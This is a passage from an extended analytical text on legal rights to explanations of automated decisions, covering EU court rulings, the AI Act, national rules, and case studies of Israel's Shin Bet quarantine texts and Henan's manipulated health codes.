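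Suppose the agency handling Nadia's claim sends her a polite, detailed letter that explains its decision by her income, when the model had actually responded to her surname. She may trust the agency more than if it had sent only a score. She is also less likely to appeal, and if she does, she will collect payslips to dispute a reason that played no part in the decision. The letter would look like a success in a survey of claimants. Someone would have to rerun the model with a different surname to discover that the decision was still unexplained.

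## The legal right to an explanation

An agency suspended Nadia's housing benefit because of a score, and so far she has depended on its willingness to explain the decision. In the European Union, she can also demand information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and most public bodies since May 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this information amounted to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, answered the main question in 2025.

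### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, the person consents, or EU or national law authorises them. Public authorities mostly have to rely on such a law, which must contain suitable safeguards. Articles 13 and 14 require whoever runs such a system to tell people about it and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request.

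None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. That phrase appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the omission was deliberate, because the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text and the negotiators left it in the preamble. They distinguished explaining how a system works from explaining one decision. Organisations must provide the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before they make a decision, so it can only concern the system. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her colleagues read it the same way. On this reading, Nadia could learn that the agency scores claims by income, address and bank account, but not why she scored 68.

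Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are separate, since someone who knows a system's logic and her own data can work out the result. This is true of the points table that Nadia's agency first used, but much less true of a large learned model, whose logic nobody can describe fully in a letter.

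### When a score counts as a decision

An organisation could also avoid the question by denying that it had made an automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received a negative report from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

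*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on the judgment, reports that a bank employee made the final decision. OQ could therefore have been left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA, which had calculated the score, said it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU prevented this by treating the score as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, but MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

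For a public authority, the test depends on how officials use a score in practice, regardless of how the procedure manual describes it. Suppose officials at Nadia's agency reviewed 1,000 high-scoring claims and suspended payments in 980 of them. The agency would struggle to argue that the officials had decided for themselves. If they had suspended 400, the score would look more like a reason to review a claim. But Nadia cannot see these figures, so she may not know whether she has a right to an explanation until she goes to court to enforce it.

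The ruling applies most directly to arrangements like those in Washington and Houston, where an outside company calculated the scores. If one agency both calculates the score and employs the official who signs the letter, that agency already has the information, so the CJEU's concern about a gap between two organisations carries less weight. SCHUFA did not settle that case, but the argument that a strongly influential score is already a decision would still apply.

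The CJEU also listed safeguards that a law must contain if it authorises automated decisions. The organisation must use suitable statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and the person must be able to obtain human intervention, state her view and challenge the result. The list did not include an explanation, although Recital 71 mentions one.

### What the explanation must contain

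The right to an explanation came from Article 15 instead. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score indicating that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that she had not received enough information. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce that ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had complied, although it had told her nothing more.

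The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and the result it reached about them. Its reasoning was close to that of Selbst and Powles. The GDPR lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. The right therefore exists to help individuals contest decisions, and the court did not base it on any claim of the public to know how organisations use such systems.

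The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The organisation cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). The sentence telling Nadia that she would have kept her payments on an income of €1,040 might therefore satisfy a court, even though it leaves out the bank account that she could most easily have explained.

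The words "actually applied" rule out a well-written letter that blames Nadia's income when the model responded to her surname. But she would need some way to discover that the letter was wrong. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal. It noted that people can check their own data under the general right of access, which would have shown Ana that the agency held last year's income. If a check requires other people's data, the organisation must give that data to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

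The same procedure applies to trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not decide this in advance. A judge or regulator must examine the secret and weigh the interests in each case. An agency in Idaho's position could no longer withhold its formula simply by calling it a trade secret. The person affected may still learn less than the judge, and then has to rely on the judge to notice what is wrong.

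Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that such a right is workable only if the model is interpretable. He considers post hoc methods too unreliable to support an appeal. He would allow full automation only with interpretable models, and never where the system predicts people's choices, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The CJEU did not go that far in CK's case, but its two requirements, that the explanation be accurate and that complexity be no excuse, are hard to meet with a model that nobody can interpret.

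The court had come closer to a ban in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. EU law required the authorities to set their search criteria in advance, and the court held that this excluded self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human review. It added that if nobody could tell why such a program had picked out a passenger, the passenger might have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

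### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, if an organisation makes a decision about someone based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

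An annex to the Act lists the systems, including those that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits and others used in education, employment, policing, migration and the courts. The annex also lists systems that manage critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

If a model had marked Ana's claim as likely fraud and a clerk had therefore searched her file for a ground to refuse it, Article 86 would help her. The GDPR might not apply, because the clerk made the decision. Under Article 86, the agency would have to disclose the part the fraud mark played, as well as the income figure in the letter. But if the model was inscrutable, the agency could describe the model's role but could not tell Ana why it had marked her claim.

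The Act would not cover some harmful systems because they are too simple. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would probably not count as AI. The GDPR does not exclude systems for being this simple.

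Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date from which most of the Act was due to apply. In July, the EU postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not among the postponed provisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged, except for provisions that have their own dates.

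Article 86 gives people very little so far. It covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The amended Act also exempts organisations whose systems were in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless they later change the design significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make even unchanged systems comply. An agency that scores claims today therefore has a strong argument that it owes Nadia nothing under Article 86 for more than three years. Lawyers could dispute the effect of postponing the classification rules, since the annex already names the high-risk uses, but the exemption for existing systems is harder to challenge.

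She may not even learn that a high-risk system was used to decide about her. The Act requires organisations to tell people when this happens, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists a grace period for this duty.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the digital omnibus. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An agency might try to use this against a claimant who wanted the information for a benefits appeal, even though that is one of the best reasons to ask for it. The consultancy usd, in its summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects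 agreement on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027.

### France, the United Kingdom and Canada

France has rules specifically for public administration. Under a 2016 law on digital government, an authority that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm must tell her so in the decision itself. If she asks, it must explain in intelligible terms how much and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, what weights it applied to her case, and which operations it carried out. These duties apply even when an official signs the decision. All but the smallest authorities must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for such decisions.

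The French Constitutional Council went further in 2018, ruling that an authority may not decide by algorithm alone if a legally protected secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works. The authority must also control the program well enough to explain in detail to the person affected how it handled her case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on a system that revises its own rules without the authority's approval. This ruling comes closest, of all the rules compared here, to the first premise of the argument from opacity, because an authority that cannot explain loses the power to decide by algorithm alone.

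Even so, the ban covers only decisions made without an official, and the legislature has made exceptions to the duty to disclose. It allowed universities to withhold the procedures they used to rank applicants on Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. The Constitutional Council accepted this in 2020 on condition that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it had used algorithms. Publishing this information helps the public judge the system and next year's applicants plan, but it comes late for applicants who have just been rejected.

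The United Kingdom has loosened its rules. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 from February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. They must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act does not call this information an explanation. People can still request "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the right of access, but British courts do not have to follow the CJEU's recent rulings on what that phrase means.

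These safeguards apply only if a decision lacks "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, which is consistent with SCHUFA. But a minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and the government is one of the largest users of automated decision systems.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal policy that binds federal departments. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an assessment of its likely impact, and the department's duties increase with the impact level. At the higher levels, the department must explain any refusal of a benefit or service without being asked, including the system's role and the main factors in the decision. Letting departments assess their own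 systems, as the immigration department did with its visa triage, weakens the directive. The directive also gives applicants no right to sue for an explanation, so they have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

| Rule | Does it cover decisions that an official signs? | What it offers for contest by the individual | What it offers for scrutiny by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only if the score largely settles the result | An explanation of the system and the result, on request | Very little, since organisations answer each person separately |
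| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Nothing in Article 86, though other articles require authorities to register systems |
| France | Yes | A notice in the decision, and details on request | Published rules for the main algorithms |
| United Kingdom, 2025 Act | Only without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Nothing in the Act, though government policy requires departments to publish records of their tools |
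| Canada | Yes | An explanation with the refusal, at the higher levels | Published impact assessments |

### Signatures, exemptions and requests

When a right applies only to fully automated decisions, a public body can avoid it by adding an official to the process. European data protection regulators have tried to prevent this by requiring that the official have the authority and competence to change the result. But an official may have both and still lack the time. If she has four minutes for each file and must write a justification whenever she departs from the algorithm's score, she will usually follow the score.

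A claimant has less need of these rights when an official truly makes the decision, because the general duty to give reasons may apply to the official. Someone like Ana loses most if her letter leaves out the fraud mark. The French rule and Article 86 suit her better than the GDPR, since both require the authority to disclose the algorithm's part in a decision that a person has signed.

Exemptions for the public interest weaken the rights further. Article 23 of the GDPR allows national laws to restrict the right of access and the rules on automated decisions for reasons including security, crime prevention, taxation, public health and social security. These include many of the fields where the state has the most power over people. A restriction must be necessary and proportionate, leave the essence of people's rights intact, and specify its scope and safeguards. A separate directive covers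 police work. It gives suspects a right of access to their data but does not mention the logic of automated decisions.

Some secrecy of this kind is reasonable, since tax evaders could use an authority's list of warning signs to avoid detection. But the Dutch government used the same argument to keep SyRI's risk indicators from the court. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* shows that an authority can give information to a judge without making it public. National laws could require this whenever an authority relies on an exemption. However, a judge who sees only the indicators will not know that the claimant's entry in the register is out of date, while the claimant might.

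The rights to an explanation in the GDPR and Article 86 also apply only if the person asks for one, whereas the CJEU has held that the prohibition in Article 22 applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Nadia therefore has to know that a program was involved and that she has a right to an explanation, and she has to ask in time. An agency has a month to answer a request under the GDPR and can extend this by two months if the request is complex, but a claimant in Germany normally has one month to object to a decision on benefits. She can object first and add her grounds later, but only if she knows this and has not already concluded that the refusal was correct.

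If the agency resists, the process takes much longer. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, and her case then went back to the German court. CK won her first judgment in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in February 2025. Both had claims against private companies over modest sums, but a claimant who has lost her rent money could not wait that long.

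Explaining decisions to individuals on request also does not provide public oversight. If 500 claimants each receive an accurate explanation, the agency still does not have to publish the pattern in them, and none of the 500 can see that most of the others had also recently moved house. An association could find the pattern by collecting the letters, much as visa applicants compare refusals on Reddit. The French and Canadian duties to publish are more useful for public oversight because they apply even if nobody complains.

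## Automated alerts that lead to compulsory quarantine

An automated alert is a warning, instruction or order that software issues when a computed score or match crosses a set limit. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some governments used software to find people who might be infected and sent stay-at-home orders to their phones. Such alerts are a hard test for the arguments about explanation, because officials may have good grounds to restrict someone before they can tell her much about why. A two-week quarantine also ends well before the GDPR's one-month deadline for answering a request for information.

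### What the state owes people in quarantine

Quarantine restricts people who may have caught a disease but may equally be healthy, unlike isolation, which separates infected people from others. People in quarantine lose their freedom for the sake of others, although they have done nothing wrong and most will turn out to be harmless.

The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in Sicily in 1984, interpret the limits that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows on rights. A restriction must have a basis in law, respond to a pressing need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. The state may not use a harsher measure than the aim requires. If it invokes public health, the measure must specifically aim to prevent disease or injury or to care for the sick. The state has to justify the restriction, and people must be able to challenge its abuse.

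The European Court of Human Rights applied similar standards in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005). Swedish authorities had confined a man with HIV to a hospital for a total of almost a year and a half. The court accepted that a state may detain someone to stop a dangerous disease from spreading, but only as a last resort. It found that Sweden had not shown that it had considered milder measures and found them insufficient.

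Public health ethics adds a duty to explain. In *Public Health Ethics* (2002), James Childress and colleagues hold that officials must justify a restriction publicly, including to the people it affects. They also hold that the restriction must be effective, proportionate and necessary, and must infringe people's freedom as little as possible. Daniels and Sabin's test for rationing, accountability for reasonableness, would lead to much the same requirements if applied to quarantine.

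A health ministry therefore owes reasons both for its policy and for each use of it. It should tell the public why, say, anyone who spent 15 minutes within two metres of a patient must stay at home for 14 days. It should also tell the person in quarantine why it thinks she had such contact, since otherwise she has little to appeal against.

### Urgency, probability, privacy and secrecy

Alerts strain this duty in four ways, most obviously through urgency. The State Comptroller of Israel's audit of contact tracing, *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission*, gives 24 to 48 hours as the most effective time between a patient's positive test and the quarantine order for their contacts. The auditors examined 76 interviews with patients in the Jerusalem district in June and July 2020 and found that about 64 per cent had begun four or more days after the test result. Writing individual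 reasons for every contact would have taken officials even longer. But urgency is mainly an argument for giving fuller reasons later. A text message can still include the date of exposure without arriving any later.

The reasons for quarantine are also only probabilities. Rosa could prove that the register was wrong, but someone in quarantine cannot prove that she is not infected, at least until a test would be reliable. The ministry's reason is that people with her kind of exposure have perhaps a 4 per cent chance of carrying the virus, and this remains true of the group even if she is healthy. She can still dispute whether the exposure happened, which is a question about her in particular, or dispute more generally whether 4 per cent is the right figure and whether a risk of that size justifies two weeks at home.

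Hanan Melcer, then deputy president of Israel's Supreme Court, relied on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a grave and irreversible danger before they have proof of it. The principle can justify acting on weak evidence, but it does not justify officials presenting that evidence as strong.

Giving reasons can also conflict with the infected person's privacy. Suppose Noa spent Tuesday evening with only one friend. If the ministry tells her that she was exposed that evening, it also reveals who has the virus. But if it withholds the time of exposure, someone else who receives an alert cannot point out that they were home alone then. A ministry could compromise by giving the date but not the hour, and by letting a reviewer who knows both speak to anyone who appeals.

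In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), the Supreme Court of Israel accepted the privacy of patients and their contacts as a reason to limit openness about phone tracking. It made an exception to the tracking for journalists, whose contacts might reveal their sources. A journalist who tested positive could refuse to be tracked, speak to a human investigator instead, and warn any sources.

Finally, the authority may want to keep its methods secret. If a security service explains how it matched two phones, it also reveals to spies and terrorists how closely it can track them. Not every health alert has this problem. The methods behind Britain's NHS COVID-19 app and QCovid, a calculator of personal risk, were published.

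### Outbreak alerts and the officials who receive them

Many health alerts go to officials instead of the public. The World Health Organization runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which gathers news reports and other public information and sorts them for signs of an outbreak. Analysts then decide which signs to follow up. *Ethical Issues in AI-Enabled Disease Surveillance* (2022) describes several similar systems. HealthMap, based at a children's hospital in Boston, searches government reports, social media and news sites in 15 languages. BlueDot, a Canadian company, combines news with airline ticket data and reports of animal disease. Many accounts credit it with the first warning of Covid-19, in late December 2019.

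In one evaluation, these systems issued alerts about human cases an average of 1.9 to 6.1 days before the WHO reported them. More than 60 per cent of first reports of epidemics come from unofficial sources, so a ministry that waited for laboratory results would miss them. But rumours and search terms are unreliable evidence, and it may be unclear how a system turned them into a warning. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from Google searches, failed to predict the peaks of the flu season.

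An official who acts on such an alert can usually find better reasons for acting than the alert. Suppose a system flags a cluster of pneumonia in a port city. The official may be unable to say why it ranked this cluster above fifty others, but she can call the hospital and ask for laboratory tests. If six patients test positive for a dangerous virus, she can cite those results as grounds for closing the market where they all worked, and she needs the alert only to explain why she investigated. Buijsman recommended the same approach for medical tools.

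If she has to act before the results arrive, for example by screening passengers from that city, she can list the reports behind the alert, admit that nobody has confirmed them and say when she will review the measure. She could not give this honest account of her uncertain reasons if the system supplied a risk score without its sources. A health ministry therefore has a practical reason to avoid buying such a system, even if no passenger ever asks for an explanation.

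### Israel's text messages

Israel used the computed match itself as the ground for restricting people. In March 2020 the government authorised the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to trace the contacts of Covid-19 patients with phone-tracking technology it used against terrorism.

According to the Supreme Court of Israel, the Ministry of Health gave the Shin Bet each patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. The Shin Bet worked out where the patient had been over the previous 14 days and who had been close by for more than 15 minutes. It sent the ministry the names and phone numbers of these contacts, with the date and place of each exposure, and the ministry texted the contacts. The government told the court that the Shin Bet's part was largely automatic.

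Michigan Public's *Israel Begins Tracking And Texting Those Possibly Exposed To The Coronavirus* quotes from one of the first messages, which addressed the recipient by name, referred to "an epidemiological investigation" and continued, "You were near someone sick with the coronavirus." The recipient had to isolate at home immediately for 14 days. The quoted text does not give the place of exposure, which the ministry had, or indicate how often the system made mistakes. A reader might also think "epidemiological investigation" meant that somebody had interviewed a patient, when a security service had compared the positions of two phones.

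The difference mattered because phone location is imprecise. The Shin Bet was supposed to find people who had been within two metres of a patient for at least 15 minutes. Sharon Perry, a phone-tracing expert quoted by Michigan Public, said that an ordinary phone can be located to within 5 or 6 metres outdoors and 10 to 20 metres indoors. The Shin Bet's secret methods may have been more accurate, but they still matched people on different floors of the same building, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). In a second audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, the State Comptroller of Israel told the ministry to reconsider the wording of its messages so that they reflected the location findings more precisely.

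The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet’s tracking system* explains that anyone who had been in contact with a confirmed patient had to quarantine for two weeks or risk a heavy fine or even prison. Separate quarantine laws imposed this duty, so an accurate message arguably only informed people of a duty they already had. But someone whom the system had wrongly matched had not met a patient, and she still had to stay at home unless she appealed and won. In her case, the message in effect created the duty, so it was an exercise of authority and not merely a warning.

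### What the appeals revealed

A July 2020 law let recipients ask the ministry to re-examine the data behind a message. They had to remain in quarantine until the ministry decided. If it refused, it had to give its reasons within 24 hours of the request. The law did not guarantee reasons to recipients who were still deciding whether to appeal.

In the first week after the tracking resumed that month, 70,949 people received a message. The number of appeals, and the share that succeeded, varied between reports:

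| Period | How many recipients appealed | What happened to the appeals |
|---|---|---|
| One week in July 2020 | About a third | The ministry upheld 54 per cent and released close to 12,000 people |
| 1 July to 26 August 2020 | Not reported | The ministry upheld about 62 per cent, rejected 13 per cent and closed the rest for other reasons |
| Figures given to parliament in February 2021 | More than half | The ministry upheld about two-thirds |

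The figures of 54 and 62 per cent are compatible because they cover different periods. The 62 per cent figure, from the State Comptroller of Israel, understates how often the ministry agreed with people when it reached a decision. Excluding cases closed without a decision, the ministry upheld more than four in five appeals.

None of these percentages is the system's error rate. People who knew they had been at home alone had more reason to appeal than people who had been in a crowded shop, so appeals probably contained more mistakes than the messages as a whole, but some wrongly matched people never appealed. The only firm conclusion about that week in July is that the ministry withdrew about one message in six (12,000 out of 70,949). Mistakes were not rare in Israel, whether or not Karlan and Kugelberg are right that few mistakes need an explanation to correct them.

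The appeals also offer those critics some support. Thousands of people got out of quarantine with a telephone call, without learning how the Shin Bet had located them. They remembered where they had been, and the ministry could check their account against its data. For this they needed to know the date and approximate place of the supposed contact, but not how the technology worked. Without those details, a person who had been wrongly alerted had to recall two weeks of her movements and guess when the contact was supposed to have happened.

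According to All Israel News, police arrested an outside contractor of the Health Ministry on suspicion of sending his former girlfriend official messages that falsely ordered her into quarantine. The ministry became suspicious only because she kept appealing. A recipient who can check a stated place and time against her diary has a better chance of noticing such a fraud at the first message.

### False matches and contacts who stayed healthy

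People have called two different kinds of quarantine "unnecessary". The first follows a false match, where the person was never near a patient or was separated from one by a wall or a floor. The second involves a true contact, who spent time close to a patient but never caught the virus. Both people spend two weeks at home and stay healthy, but the authority has made a mistake only in the first case.

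Suppose a ministry sends 1,000 quarantine messages, 600 to true contacts and 400 to people matched by mistake. Forty of the true contacts are infected, so the other 960 people stay at home without protecting anyone. When it sends the messages, the ministry cannot tell which true contacts carry the virus, but one in fifteen of them does. If that risk is high enough to justify quarantine, the ministry treats all 600 correctly, including the 560 who are healthy. It has no such justification for quarantining the other 400, because the rule does not apply to them.

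These groups need different kinds of reasons. A falsely matched person needs to know where and when the ministry thinks she met a patient, so that she can correct the mistake. Her case supports Vredenburgh's argument from informed self-advocacy. The same details do not help a healthy person who did meet a patient, because she cannot dispute them. She can object only that the rule is too strict, and to judge this she needs the evidence behind the policy, including the share of contacts who turn out to be infected. Childress and colleagues, and Daniels and Sabin, provide standards for this kind of public justification.

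Israeli auditors reported that between 3.5 and 4.6 per cent of the contacts the Shin Bet found through phone tracking tested positive. The ministry's figure, which excluded family members and people counted twice, was 7.3 per cent. About 24 per cent of the contacts whom patients named in interviews tested positive. On the unadjusted figures, phone tracking sent between 20 and 30 people into quarantine for each infected person it found, while interviews sent about four.

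The tracking may still have been worthwhile, because interviews missed many people. Patients forget whom they sat beside on a bus and may not know the person's name. In July and August 2020 the Shin Bet found three times as many contacts as the interviewers did, and only about 7 per cent of all the contacts appeared on both lists. By early August the ministry had sent the Shin Bet the details of 62,219 patients, of whom 17,719 (28.5 per cent) were among the contacts the agency had located. Its contribution later fell, and by December tracking alone accounted for 7 per cent of detected cases (Lubell, 2021, *Israeli Supreme Court bans unlimited COVID-19 mobile phone tracking*).

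Estimates of the number of needless quarantines differ widely. The Jerusalem Post attributes a figure of around 400,000 people to Justice Yitzhak Amit. Melcer, who referred to Amit's opinion in the same case, wrote of tens of thousands. The 400,000 figure is hard to interpret because it came without a definition. By 3 August 2020 the Shin Bet had located 499,577 contacts, some of them more than once, and about 482,000 had not tested positive. A count of everyone who stayed healthy would therefore probably have passed 400,000 long before the judges ruled the following March. If the figure counts only false matches, it is far more damaging to the government but also much harder to establish, since nobody checked the messages of people who did not appeal.

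### The Supreme Court's ruling

Four civil rights organisations challenged the tracking law in the Supreme Court of Israel, complaining, among other things, that it let the state send people into quarantine for up to two weeks without reasons or explanation. Seven judges decided the case on 1 March 2021 (*בג"ץ 6732/20*, 2021; in English, HCJ 6732/20), and the Permanent Mission of Israel in Geneva's *Surveillance Technology against COVID19* gives the vote as six to one. The court did not decide the case on the quarantine complaint. President Esther Hayut accepted that a quarantine order restricts a person's liberty, but she attributed this restriction to the quarantine laws and concentrated on privacy.

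Hayut also left the tracking law in place. The law let the government authorise Shin Bet tracking for up to 21 days at a time, and required it to consider each time the danger from the virus, the alternatives, the benefit of tracking and the harm to privacy. She faulted how the government had used this power. It had repeatedly renewed the authorisation, making 12 declarations in all, and had never reduced its scope, although circumstances had changed a great deal. The number of human investigators had tripled to about 3,000, and some 3.6 million residents had received at least one dose of a vaccine. Both the Privacy Protection Authority and the Shin Bet itself had recommended using the system less.

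The government had set no measurable criteria for its decisions. Ministers had received plenty of data, but Hayut could not tell which figures they considered decisive or what change in them would have altered the result. According to The Jerusalem Post, Justice Neal Hendel asked how low daily infections would have to fall before the state would limit the tracking, and got no answer. An answer was possible, since the Shin Bet's deputy head had suggested in December that the service should eventually track every patient only when new cases exceeded 4,000 a day.

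The court ordered that, from 14 March, the Shin Bet could trace only the contacts of patients who did not cooperate with investigators or who reported no contacts. To keep using the system, the government also had to adopt measurable criteria, present them to a parliamentary committee and publish them. Hayut explained that criteria would guide the government's discretion and allow parliament and the courts to review decisions that seriously infringed a basic right.

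The ruling thus supports the public's claim to reasons more directly than the individual's. It fits the publicity requirement, because without criteria nobody could check whether the government was using an exceptional power within its limits. The order did not require the ministry to put more information in its text messages. But the individual appeals did contribute to the result, as Hayut cited the high proportion that succeeded as further evidence that the tracking now had limited benefit. If recipients had been unable to challenge the messages, the court would have known less about the policy.

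Secrecy made this scrutiny harder but did not prevent it. Cahane (2021), in *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem*, reports that the rules governing the Shin Bet's system are confidential and that the parliamentary committee overseeing the service normally meets in private. The public did not know about the database behind the system until journalists revealed it in March 2020. The judges heard a Shin Bet representative without the petitioners present, and a parliamentary committee withheld parts of the auditors' report. The auditors could still publish how many contacts tested positive. Even if a security service has good reason to hide how it locates a phone, that reason does not justify withholding its error rate.

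In *Ben Meir*, a year earlier, the judges had called the system "a coercive mechanism that is not entirely transparent" and suggested that the government consider telling the public more about how it collected the information. They accepted the system then because of the emergency. By 2021 the emergency had lasted a year, and the government had had ample time to work out its reasons. A ministry can be excused for sending only a brief message on the day it learns of an infection, but urgency is a poor excuse for renewing the same policy every three weeks without criteria.

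### China's health codes

The opacity mostly hid how unreliable the system was in Israel, but in the Chinese province of Henan it hid a deliberate decision to use quarantine rules against people who were not a health risk.

From February 2020, Chinese cities and provinces introduced apps that gave each user a coloured code. Green let people move freely, yellow required a week of self-isolation and red required two weeks of quarantine (Thornton, 2023). No law clearly obliged anyone to install an app, but people needed to show a code to use public transport or enter public places. The colour depended partly on what users reported about themselves and partly on their location, which the system took from transport records, phone masts and the codes they scanned at entrances.

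Local governments added much of the other data, such as the number of cases in an area, and they could change the rules that turned the data into a colour. In Suzhou, engineers modified the program at the request of local officials, who could then mark the city's 8 million migrant workers as provisionally safe and later withdraw that status. A person whose code turned red could not tell from the colour whether she had passed near a patient, officials had tightened a rule, or someone had changed her entry.

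In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors protested in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in May, and others planned to join them in June. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reports that several depositors said their health codes were green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station. Official data listed no risk areas anywhere in Henan. Some depositors who had stayed at home scanned Zhengzhou entrance codes remotely, and their health codes turned red as well. A worker on the city's hotline blamed a database error.

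The city's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that only 446 of these depositors were in Zhengzhou, so the other 871 could not have spread the virus there. The authorities punished five officials, who, Thornton writes, had tampered with the codes without medical cause.

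A truthful explanation would not have made these red codes legitimate. If an official had written to each depositor, "We turned your code red to keep you away from the protest," everybody would have understood the decision, but it would still have been an abuse. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state that restricts rights on public health grounds must aim to prevent disease. As with Robodebt, the authority acted outside its powers.

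A duty to state reasons could still have made the abuse harder to carry out. To give a depositor a medical reason, the officials would have had to invent a patient, a place or a risk area, which she could have checked against official data or her own movements. By showing her only a red code, they avoided making any claim she could check. Schauer's point about reasons applies here, because an official who writes that everyone who has visited a certain district must quarantine invites questions about why other visitors still have green codes.

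The depositors found the pattern by comparing their cases. One red code might have been a mistake, but hundreds among customers of the same four banks were difficult to explain by infection. An individual statement of reasons would not have revealed the pattern. An independent body with access to records of who changed the codes, and on what grounds, could have found it within hours. Lazar's argument for public checks on power therefore fits the case well. Volkov could also accept the example, since the opacity led to a clear violation of the depositors' rights. Neither argument depends on the software being too complicated to understand, because officials had overridden its normal operation.

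The abuse also damaged perceived legitimacy. Hu Xijin, a former editor of a nationalist newspaper who did not generally criticize the government's Covid policy, wrote that such misuse "jeopardizes authority of the system and the public's support". People who think a red code may be political have less reason to obey one that is medically justified.

Three weeks after the officials were punished, codes turned red again. Nine depositors from different provinces told Sixth Tone that their codes had changed although they had not left their cities. Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong, called the Zhengzhou hotline and her code turned green within minutes, but the staff did not explain the change. One depositor said that about 400 of them had been planning to travel to Zhengzhou that day. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an overnight system upgrade and said it had corrected the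 errors by 8 a.m. The upgrade may have gone wrong, but the hotline had also blamed a database error in June, and the depositors had no way to check whether the new explanation was more truthful.

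## Automated health warnings computed by a published formula

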